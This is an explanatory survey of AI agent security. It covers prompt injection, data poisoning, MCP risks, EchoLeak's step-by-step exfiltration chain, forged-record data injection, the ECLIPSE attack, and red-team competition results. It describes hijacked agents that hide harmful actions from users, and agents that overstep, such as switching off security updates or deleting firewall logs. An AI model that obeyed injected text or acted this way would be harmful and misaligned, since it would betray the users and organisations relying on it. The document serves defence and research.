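# Security risks of AI agents: prompt injection, data poisoning and software exploitation in connected and industrial settings

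## What is an AI agent, and where can an attacker reach it?

An AI agent is a computer program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, often over many steps. The model is usually a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. While a chatbot answers questions, an agent running on the same model can also send an email, run code, query a database or file a request for payment. AI agent security concerns how an attacker can turn that ability to act against the people who rely on the agent.

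The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues a goal for its user and relies on outside tools to do so. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The NIST definition is more helpful for security purposes because it separates the model from the software around it, and an attacker can target either one.

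NIST asked the public how new the security risks of AI agents are. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats, and that established security practice still applies but needs adapting. This agreement is weak evidence about the size of the threat, because people who answer a public call about agent security probably already think it is a problem. It does suggest that practitioners see agent security as a difficult extension of an existing discipline rather than a wholly new one.

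### One cycle of an agent's work

Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that reads supplier emails, checks stock, places orders and files payment requests. The ordinary software around the model, which engineers often call the harness, takes it through a cycle like this one.

1. The purchasing manager has written standing instructions: keep at least 400 bearings of a certain type in stock, buy only from approved suppliers, file a payment request when an invoice matches an order. An email now arrives in which a supplier announces a higher price from next month.
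2. The harness assembles the context, meaning everything the model will have before it when it decides: the manager's instructions, a list of available tools, the email, and any stored documents or notes that seem relevant.
3. The model produces a decision in the form of a short structured text, with the name of a tool (the stock query) and a part number.
4. The harness carries out the tool call. It sends the query to the warehouse database and logs in with a credential that the company has issued to the agent.
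5. The database returns a result, 310 bearings, and the harness adds that number to the context.
6. The model makes its next decision from the longer context. This time it requests an order for 200 bearings at the old price.

The cycle repeats until the model writes a final message instead of calling another tool. The invoice arrives a week later and starts a new round, which ends in a payment request.

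The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions on the database or the accounts system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, therefore recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before anything runs. The manager's instructions, the supplier's email and the database result all reach the model as one run of text, with no structural line between instructions and data (*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, 2026). Anyone who can add text to the context may therefore be able to influence the next action.

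### The parts, and who can write to them

The purchasing agent has six parts that an attacker might want to change or copy.

| Part | In the purchasing agent | Who can write to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The language model that picks each next step | Its developer and, indirectly, anyone whose text enters the training data |
| Instructions | The manager's standing rules | The manager and the staff who configure the agent |
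| Tools | Email, stock query, order form, payment request | The programmers who maintain them, inside or outside the company |
| Retrieval store | Catalogues, contracts and price lists that the agent can look up | Staff who file documents, and suppliers whose documents they file |
| Memory | Notes from earlier work, such as a supplier's usual delivery time | The harness and the agent itself |
| Credentials | Passwords and access tokens for the mailbox, database and accounts system | The IT department |

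An agent's memory is less private than it looks because it can include information from outsiders. In the system that *MemLineage* (2026) describes, the harness adds entries at a user's request, and the agent adds them when it decides that an observation is worth keeping, which may be based on a stranger's email. Suppose a supplier writes that its bank details have changed and the agent saves a note of the change. Next month the note returns to the context as one of the agent's own records, and unless the harness stored its origin, nothing distinguishes it from a note that the manager requested.

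Credentials are different because an attacker gains more by reading them than by changing them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from cyber agencies in five countries, warns that attackers can steal an agent's keys when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among agents or protect them poorly. An attacker with the purchasing agent's token can file payment requests under the agent's identity without deceiving the model.

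*SoK* lists the components that would undermine the whole system if compromised: the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its standing instructions, the layer that executes tools, the storage for secrets, and the pipeline that indexes a company's own documents for retrieval. The manufacturer has to be able to trust all of these. It cannot trust the supplier mailbox in the same way, because the mailbox is meant to receive messages from strangers.

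### How agents connect to tools: the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The Model Context Protocol project compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same plug. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025) describes three components: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the agent application and keeps the full conversation. It creates a separate client for each connection to a server, and each server offers some tools or data. For the purchasing agent, one server might give access to the mailbox, another to the stock database and a third to the accounts system. A client requests a server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The model uses the descriptions to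 choose among the tools. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads (not users) of its main software kits. The protocol's new version drops the persistent session between client and server, so every request now carries its own identifying details.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves much of the security to whoever builds with it. The current draft of its specification recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a tool call. It does require clients to distrust a server's own labels for how its tools behave, unless the server is trusted. In a May 2026 guidance paper, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) judged that the standard had spread faster than its security model had developed. It also objected that a server can often change what it does after a user has approved it, without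 fresh approval. The July version of the specification later tightened several login checks, so the NSA's remarks on sessions in particular describe the older design. Users also mix tools from many sources, which no single server can prevent, and a March 2026 post from the MCP project accordingly locates the risk in the combination of tools in use at one time.

### Three routes in

An attacker's first route is the text that the agent reads. The attacker puts instructions into an email, an invoice or a web page, and the model follows them as though its user had written them. This is prompt injection, and it is called indirect when the instructions are in content that the agent reads on someone else's behalf, as they are here. *SoK* describes a software example in which an attacker adds a line to a project's introductory file, addressed to any AI that reads it, and the agent downloads and runs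 a harmful program. The attack worked only because the agent was designed both to trust the file and to run the command without a check.

Data poisoning, the second route, corrupts what the agent has learned or looks up. If the manufacturer trained its model further on old purchasing records, an attacker who had slipped in false ones could teach it to favour one supplier. The false records could also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. A doctored catalogue in the retrieval store or a false note in memory could mislead the agent without any further training. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* and *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) both treat memory as a separate entry point. *Securing Agentic AI* distinguishes poisoned memory, which can influence every later decision that retrieves it, from an injected instruction, which typically affects a single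 interaction.

The third route is the code around the model. Harnesses, tools and connectors have the same kinds of flaws as other software. The NSA paper reports cases in which open-source MCP agents passed unchecked inputs to simple tools, so that attackers could run their own commands. In the purchasing agent, the weak point might be the part-number field of the stock query, if the database software treats certain characters there as a command. The attacker may still need the model to pass the input along, but the flaw they exploit is in the software.

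These routes overlap. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and inject instructions, because its output goes straight into the agent's context. The false bank details in the earlier example arrive as text and cause harm as stored data. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) identifies seven trust boundaries in and around an agent, including those between user and agent, outside content and agent, and memory and future sessions, and notes that one attack may cross several in sequence. Closing off one route may therefore not stop an attack that began there.

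Other sources classify the threats differently. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by origin: flaws within the agent, attacks from outside, and problems that arise when the agent interacts with tools and other agents. NIST sets aside the vulnerabilities that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks, to concentrate on those that come from the embedded model. That focus is sensible for a research agenda but would be a poor guide for the manufacturer, whose attacker has no reason to prefer a new method to a familiar one. The practical difference between the two kinds of vulnerability is in the defences: *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes those against traditional injection into databases and web pages as mature, and prompt injection as an open problem.

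### Where an attacker stands, and what the attacker wants

The easiest position for an attacker to obtain is that of a stranger who knows the purchasing department's email address. This attacker cannot see the manager's instructions or the list of tools and has to guess at both, though it is easy to guess that the company's agent can probably pay invoices. A genuine supplier is better placed, with an approved account, documents in the retrieval store and some experience of how the agent replies. People who publish web pages or datasets are further removed and may never have heard of the manufacturer.

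Whoever writes or runs one of the agent's tools is closer to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent much like this one, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow and gains the ability to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. An employee can exploit the same weakness. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it deletes them.

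These attackers have different aims, but security engineers classify the damage by which of three properties a system loses. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information receive it. The purchasing agent would breach confidentiality if hidden text in one supplier's email led it to reply with a rival's price quotes. Integrity means that records and actions stay as authorised people intended. It fails when the agent changes the account number on a supplier's file and the next payment request sends the money to a thief. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker could send the agent requests that set off an endless series of stock checks, until it exhausts its computing budget and the bearings go unordered. The NSA notes that this kind of overload can be hard to tell from legitimate heavy use.

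### Hijacked agents and agents that overstep

An agent can also do damage when nobody has attacked it. The five-country guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they require restarts. Similarly, a purchasing agent told never to run out of bearings might buy ten years' supply. Both agents pursue their operator's goal by means the operator would have refused, whereas a hijacked agent pursues a goal set by someone else.

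NIST counts both as security risks, since a model that nobody has tampered with can still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges accidental harm, but its brief focuses on attacks. There is a good case for keeping the two separate. An attacker looks for the weakest point and tries again after a failure, so a low rate of accidents in normal use is weak evidence of how the same agent will fare against an adversary. Some safeguards help with both. A cap on order size, for example, limits both the ten-year purchase and a fraudulent one. But prompt injection, data poisoning and software exploitation are all ways to hijack an agent, and an agent that oversteps without being attacked is a separate subject.

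## Why do agents obey instructions hidden in the data they read?

A language model has no separate channel for commands. It processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of a word, and repeatedly calculates which token is likely to come next, given all the tokens so far. The purchasing manager's rules and the supplier's email reach it as one sequence of tokens. The harness usually inserts labels to mark where the instructions end and outside data begins. However, these labels are also tokens, and the model has only learned from examples to give more weight to the text after some labels than after others. Nothing in the calculation stops a sentence in the email from influencing the next tool call.

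*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a competition for attention, the part of the model's calculation that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. An attack succeeds if the attacker's text draws enough influence away from the developer's and user's instructions. Many attacks exploit models' tendency to favour instructions that are recent or sound authoritative.

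An agent that ignored every request in outside text would be of little use. If a supplier writes "please quote our invoice number with your payment", the manager would want the agent to include it. The model therefore has to select which requests to act on, using the same next-token calculation.

Stricter rules help only up to a point, because a rule is more text in the same sequence as the data the model reads. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five model configurations fictional customer profiles, a policy on which details they could pass on, and a memo claiming that the protected details were required. Stricter wording of the policy reduced disclosures overall. Under the strictest version, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, but the three Claude configurations still disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions. The test was small, with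 120 calls in total, and measured what the models proposed to send, not actual leaks, but it shows that a written prohibition can work on one model and fail on another.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection, since the 1990s. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose the purchasing agent's stock query inserts a part number into an SQL command. If an attacker enters a quotation mark followed by their own command, the database can treat the quotation mark as the end of the part number and run the attacker's command.

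Parameterised queries solve the problem. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder for the part number and supplies the number separately. The database fixes the command's structure before filling the placeholder, so it treats whatever it receives there as a value, even if it contains a complete SQL command.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against trying to fix prompt injection in the same way as SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, explains that a database handles commands and values differently, so programmers can enforce a distinction that already exists. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, or mark certain passages as data, but the underlying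 technology has no such distinction. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection can be.

David C warns that a developer who thinks of prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection may expect a complete fix and buy a product that claims to provide one. He wants developers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and assume that an attacker who can reach it may be able to use all its tools. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became common. He fears a repeat as developers build generative AI into most applications.

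David C's account of the mechanism is sound, but a model can still learn to tell instructions from data most of the time without any built-in boundary. Unlike the separation in a parameterised query, this learned separation is not guaranteed to hold for inputs that nobody has tried. The account also concerns current language models, so it might not apply to an architecture that processed instructions and data differently.

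### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker enters instructions into the agent's input, for example by typing them into a chat window. David C's example of an indirect injection is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that any AI reading it should approve the candidate. The recruiter types only a harmless request to assess the CV.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues, along with Liu and colleagues, with introducing and systematising the indirect form. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), demonstrated it against several applications already in use. In one demonstration, hidden text on a web page caused a chatbot to override its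 own rules. Their work widened the range of possible attackers because indirect injection, unlike direct injection, doesn't require access to the agent, only the ability to put text somewhere the agent will look.

### How attackers write the text

Wang and colleagues collected 78 papers on prompt injection published up to October 2025, of which 37 describe attacks. In 23 of those, the attacker writes the injected text by hand or uses simple rules of thumb. In the other 14, a program searches for wording that works.

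| Method | Papers | How the attacker produces the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual template | 16 | Writes instructions that sound recent or authoritative |
| Generation by a model | 3 | Has another language model write the instructions from a set of rules |
| Structural encoding | 4 | Disguises the instructions in a code such as Base64, in pictures made of characters or in a file's layout |
| Gradient search | 6 | Uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording bring the desired output closer |
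| Genetic search or sampling | 8 | Tries many variants, keeps those that work best and alters them again |

Gradient search normally requires a copy of the model's weights. It often produces a string of tokens that is meaningless to a human reader but pushes the model towards the attacker's goal. Genetic search and sampling need only some response from the target, such as a score or a sign that an attempt succeeded, so they are better suited to commercial agents whose weights are secret. Of the 37 papers, 28 assume that the attacker has no access to the model's internals.

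These numbers measure what researchers have studied rather than what criminals do. The categories are also broad, and the manual templates include some attacks on training data, which are really data poisoning. But Wang and colleagues use them to warn that most tests of defences still rely on hand-written templates, so a defence can score well without being tested against text that a program has optimised.

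### EchoLeak: from an incoming email to stolen data

EchoLeak was an indirect injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work emails and files. The security firm Aim Labs discovered it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses Aim Labs' account to reconstruct the attack, each step of which got past a different safeguard.

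1. **The email arrives.** The attacker sends an employee a message with no malware or attachment. Microsoft had a classifier, a program that sorts messages into suspicious and harmless, to catch injection attempts. The attacker phrased the instructions as a business request to the human recipient, and the classifier missed them.
2. **Copilot retrieves it.** The employee later asks Copilot a question about internal matters. Copilot fetches the email as relevant material and places it in the same context as confidential files. Least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task needs, failed here because a stranger's text could now influence a model with access to company secrets.
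3. **Copilot writes a link.** Following the email, Copilot puts confidential details into a web address in its answer. Anyone who opens the address sends those details to the attacker's server as part of the request. Microsoft had a filter to remove outside links, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them. The attacker had Copilot use another valid notation, which places the address separately at the end of the text.
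4. **The link becomes an image.** A link still needs a click, and a cautious employee might not click. The attacker therefore had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, which the chat window tries to load automatically. This removed the user's caution as a safeguard.
5. **The data leaves through Microsoft.** The browser had a list of approved sites for loading images, and the attacker's server was not on it. A Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch other web addresses on request. The attacker routed the image address through Teams, which contacted the attacker's server and delivered the details.

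The email also included an instruction not to mention it as a source, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" and suggests that other assistants that use retrieval may be vulnerable to it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft reported no exploitation by real attackers. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration against a real product rather than a known theft. Reddy and Gujral's claim that it was the first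 prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system seems too strong. Willison, in a blog post with the same title as Ravia's, describes EchoLeak as an extension of a pattern already seen in a dozen products, where a user had to click the link. EchoLeak's more notable advance was removing the need for that click.

The last three steps exploited weaknesses in ordinary web software, so Microsoft could close that path without giving the model a reliable way to recognise commands. After that fix, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw that let an outsider obtain information from Copilot. It classifies the flaw as command injection, as INCIBE does EchoLeak. That category also covers conventional software flaws, so the label alone does not show that the later case was a prompt injection.

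### Agent data injection: false facts instead of commands

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it a new command. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that the data an agent receives mixes trusted and untrusted content. When a mailbox tool returns an email, the agent can normally trust the sender's address, which the mail service supplies, but the body may contain anything a stranger chose to write. In agent data injection, the attacker writes untrusted text that the model mistakes for trusted data.

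Suppose the purchasing manager has told the agent to accept new bank details only from a supplier's registered address. A thief sends an email from another address. Its body imitates the end of one email record and the start of a second, with the registered address in the sender field. The model reads this single email as two. The agent then applies the manager's rule correctly but accepts the thief's bank details, because the second email appears to come from the registered address.

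Choi and colleagues express the difference as a formula, simplified here. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. The sign ≈ means the model produces almost the same output in both cases.

- Instruction injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)
- Agent data injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

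A model can behave as though the attacker's text were part of its instructions or part of the trusted data. A defence that keeps outside text away from the instructions blocks only the first kind of attack.

Even an inexact forgery can work. Tools mark the boundaries between fields with characters such as quotation marks and brackets. An SQL attacker has to use the exact character the database recognises, and a program can neutralise that character by placing another in front of it. Language models can mistake neutralised or similar characters for real boundaries. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, neutralised quotation marks misled the model in 41.8% of attempts, and dollar signs used in place of quotation marks misled it in 38.8%. Removing every character that might pass for a boundary sharply reduced the attacks, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths the agent needed to read.

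Choi and colleagues demonstrated the method on commercial agents. A false product review led web-browsing agents to click "Buy Now" when trying to open more reviews, because the review reused the button's internal number. A forged maintainer comment on a software project led coding agents to run a harmful command. In a third attack, the description of a stranger's proposed code change contained a fake record of the agent fetching the code and receiving a harmless version. The agents reviewed that version and merged the real, malicious change without reading it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

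Detectors find little to flag in such text. One filter for injected commands flagged 326 of 935 ordinary instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections. Checking whether the agent is still doing what its user asked also fails, because the agent is still doing that task. Human approval was also a weak safeguard in these demonstrations. The coding agents asked before acting, but they justified the request with the forged facts, so a user would probably have agreed.

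The attack depends on the attacker knowing or working out the format of the data the agent receives. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent from OpenAI, resisted the false-button attack because it gave page elements random identifiers that the attacker could not predict.

### Will agents always be vulnerable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) go further in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, arguing that even reliably separating instructions from data would not be enough. They give the example of an email in which someone requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no hidden command, but the agent still needs to know whether the approval is real. If it disregards all such statements, it will also reject genuine approvals.

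Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend this from sharing information to taking actions. An attacker can lie about any of these five factors, choosing a lie that, if true, would make the action appropriate.

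They prove a simple theorem about such cases. Suppose the purchasing agent sees the same evidence whether a supplier really has changed banks or a thief has written the email. Because the evidence is identical, the agent must update the account number with the same probability, *p*, in both situations. It then helps the thief with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the supplier with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

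The proof is correct, but it applies only if the agent cannot tell the situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not proved that every deployment contains such indistinguishable pairs, and that a trustworthy check removes the ambiguity. For instance, the manufacturer could phone the supplier on a number already on file. But they argue that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new contexts. This is plausible for a general assistant that handles all of someone's email, but less convincing for a purchasing agent that can take only a few dangerous actions, because the company can require a check before each one.

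The theorem also doesn't show how often an agent will fail. If only one in a hundred of these ambiguous emails came from a thief, an agent that accepted them all would be wrong 1% of the time, although an attacker could raise that share by sending more. The proof does not depend on language models, so a human clerk with the same email and no telephone would face the same choice. David C's argument, by contrast, is about how models process text. A new kind of model might overcome the problem he describes and still be unable to tell whether a supplier had changed banks.

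Their experiments support the weaker claim that today's agents are easy to mislead about context. One language model repeatedly rewrote emails to make an email assistant send replies that its user had not authorised. The original emails succeeded in under 1% of cases, and the rewritten ones in 96.7%. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. The conditions favoured the attacker, who could read the assistant's standing instructions. Those instructions also told the assistant to send appropriate replies without asking the user, which removed one check that could have exposed the forgery.

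Developers have made progress in training models to resist injection. In tests by Choi and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defences followed only 0.2% of ordinary instruction injections. In an earlier benchmark described in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded about one time in four. The two tests used different attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is probably large. Newer models can also be better at judging context. When a colleague's email combined a permitted request with a forbidden one, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that GPT-5.2 carried out the forbidden request in 65% of scenarios, while the later GPT-5.4 did so in 34%.

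This progress is strongest against attacks that resemble the ones developers already know. Data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time against the same GPT-5.2 agent that resisted almost all injected commands. Training against injection can also fail to teach a model what it is allowed to do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injection, on emails that falsely claimed the user's authorisation. It sent unauthorised replies to 88% of them, compared with 54% for the original model. Both models did almost as badly without the false claim, so their main weakness was recognising what the user had permitted.

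Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian still recommend combining two defences. The first is further training on pairs of situations that look alike but differ in what the user has authorised. The second is a separate system that checks claims against reliable records, since a model cannot learn from training alone whether a particular supplier has changed its bank.

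## How often does prompt injection succeed, and who is using it?

Researchers measure how often prompt injection succeeds by attacking agents in simulated workplaces and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of attacked tasks) in which the attacker reaches the goal. Published rates range from zero to almost 100%, sometimes for the same model. Much of that spread comes from differences in how skilled the attacker is, how many tries the attacker gets, how much the user leaves for the agent to decide, and how strictly the researchers define success.

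### AgentDojo, a test that models have outgrown

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo in 2024, and it became the most popular benchmark for prompt injection. It simulates a bank, a travel service, an office workspace and the messaging service Slack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that each episode pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's task. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to transfer money to a different account. AgentDojo then checks the agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulated accounts to decide whether the attack worked.

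Measured success rates depend on how success is defined. AgentDojo's own check requires the agent to complete the attacker's task with the correct details. *Render Before Reading* (2026) adds a relaxed measure that also counts failed attempts, such as a transfer with the wrong amount. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, used two measures on the same kind of test. A language model acting as judge classed 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, compared with 15.4% for an automatic check. Wang and colleagues suspect that simple pass-or-fail checks generally miss attacks that achieve the attacker's aim without meeting the exact criteria.

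Current models usually resist AgentDojo's original attacks, which use fixed text written in advance. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran one of these attacks against two recent models in the banking setting, and it succeeded against neither in 20 episodes. This sample is small, and a model with a true failure rate of 14% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 20 episodes without a failure. When *aiAuthZ* added a gateway that checks each tool call, however, the gateway blocked seven calls by the models that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes.

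An attack success rate of zero can also reflect general caution, since an agent that hesitates over every payment will look secure. *Render Before Reading* recorded no successful attacks under AgentDojo's default instructions, but its agents often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks with new wording can still succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks automatically, tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a detector in front of it. The detector stopped every fixed attack, but 8.2% of the generated attacks succeeded, a higher rate than the fixed attacks had achieved with no detector.

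### When the agent has to act on what it reads

Another limitation of AgentDojo's tasks, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the user's request usually determines in advance what the agent should do, so a defence can score well by making the agent ignore outside text. That approach would not work for the purchasing agent, which needs outside text to do its job.

*AutoDojo* found that attacks succeed more often when users leave more decisions to the agent. In the banking setting, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the choice of action open and in 13.9% when the user specified the task fully.

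Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, around five kinds of task in which the agent's next step depends on what it has just read. The examples below apply these tasks to the purchasing agent.

| What the agent must do | What the attacker changes |
| --- | --- |
| Use a tool that the manager named, such as the stock query | The tool: the agent files a payment instead |
| Copy a detail from a document, such as an account number | The detail: the agent pays the wrong account |
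| Follow an if-then rule, such as "reorder if stock is below 400" | The facts: a false stock figure triggers the order |
| Compare or calculate, such as finding the cheapest quote | The reasoning: the agent picks a dearer supplier |
| Follow instructions in a file that the manager chose | The file: it now contains a harmful instruction as well |

Of the eight defences they tested, the best almost eliminated attacks that switched the tool or abused the instruction file, since a program can check whether the manager permitted a tool. Attacks on copied details, if-then rules and calculations still often succeeded under every defence. In those attacks, the agent uses a permitted tool for a permitted purpose, and only the account number or the choice of supplier is wrong. Progent, the defence that best stopped tool switching, also left the agent unable to complete most of its legitimate tasks.

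Wang and colleagues ran AgentPI only on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The pattern is more likely to hold for them because it follows from what the defences check, and it also fits the earlier results on agent data injection.

### Long tasks and the ECLIPSE attack

A long task gives an attacker more opportunities to influence the agent, but the attack can also fail at more points. If the attacker's goal takes six tool calls, the agent has to make all six in a workable order. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for this situation and tests it on 120 harmful tasks, nearly all of which involve at least five calls.

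The ECLIPSE attack first works out a sequence of tool calls in a simulation and repairs it until it achieves the goal. It then rewrites the sequence as an ordinary-sounding work request that names no tools. The attacker also edits the tool descriptions so that each tool appears to lead naturally to the next. If the agent repeats itself or strays from the task, the attack adds a note to the latest tool result that a routine step is unfinished.

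With no outside filter, ECLIPSE succeeded in 96.7% of tasks on a DeepSeek agent, 85.8% on GPT-5.6 Luna and 77.5% on Claude Sonnet 5. When Zhao and colleagues added a second language model to monitor for attacks, the rates fell to 69.2%, 52.5% and 60.0%. A cruder attack, which appends a harmful instruction to the request, succeeded in 78.3% of tasks on the unfiltered DeepSeek agent but in none on Claude Sonnet 5, so resistance to an obvious attack evidently did not protect Sonnet 5 from a disguised one.

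These rates assume an unusually powerful attacker, who is the agent's user and also controls the text that its tools supply. A stranger emailing the purchasing department has neither advantage. Someone who publishes a malicious tool controls that tool's text but cannot write the user's request. ECLIPSE is therefore better evidence about a dishonest insider with control over tools than about the indirect injections that most companies worry about.

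### What the public competitions found

Fixed benchmarks don't capture the new attacks people can invent. Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a public red-teaming competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including repeated successes against every model on every behaviour participants targeted.

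Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was wider when the goal was a forbidden action, at 36.8% against 4.2%. The overall rate was 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. The 12.7% figure is probably higher because the organisers divided successes by user sessions, and one session can include several attempts.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one try per behaviour, the attacks made the models break their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. After ten tries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones.

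*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later round with a harder goal. Participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hide this from the user in its final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

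Attacks transferred unevenly between models. The 44 attacks in the replay set that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A criminal with a good template may not need to know which model a company uses.

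Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message, which seems too strong. They reason that participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess. But the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners and people trying out ideas, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. An expert with the same information could do better than the average.

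Gray Swan now runs the competition regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. It also mentions a separate bug bounty, a contest that pays people for reporting flaws in the agent software that companies sell.

### Current models and stronger attackers

Developers publish some results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's have been the most detailed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments, with safeguards off and an attacker that adapted to the model's responses. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for its successor, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement if Anthropic tested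 both models under the same conditions. Zero successes in 129 scenarios would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, if the scenarios are representative of what browser agents encounter.

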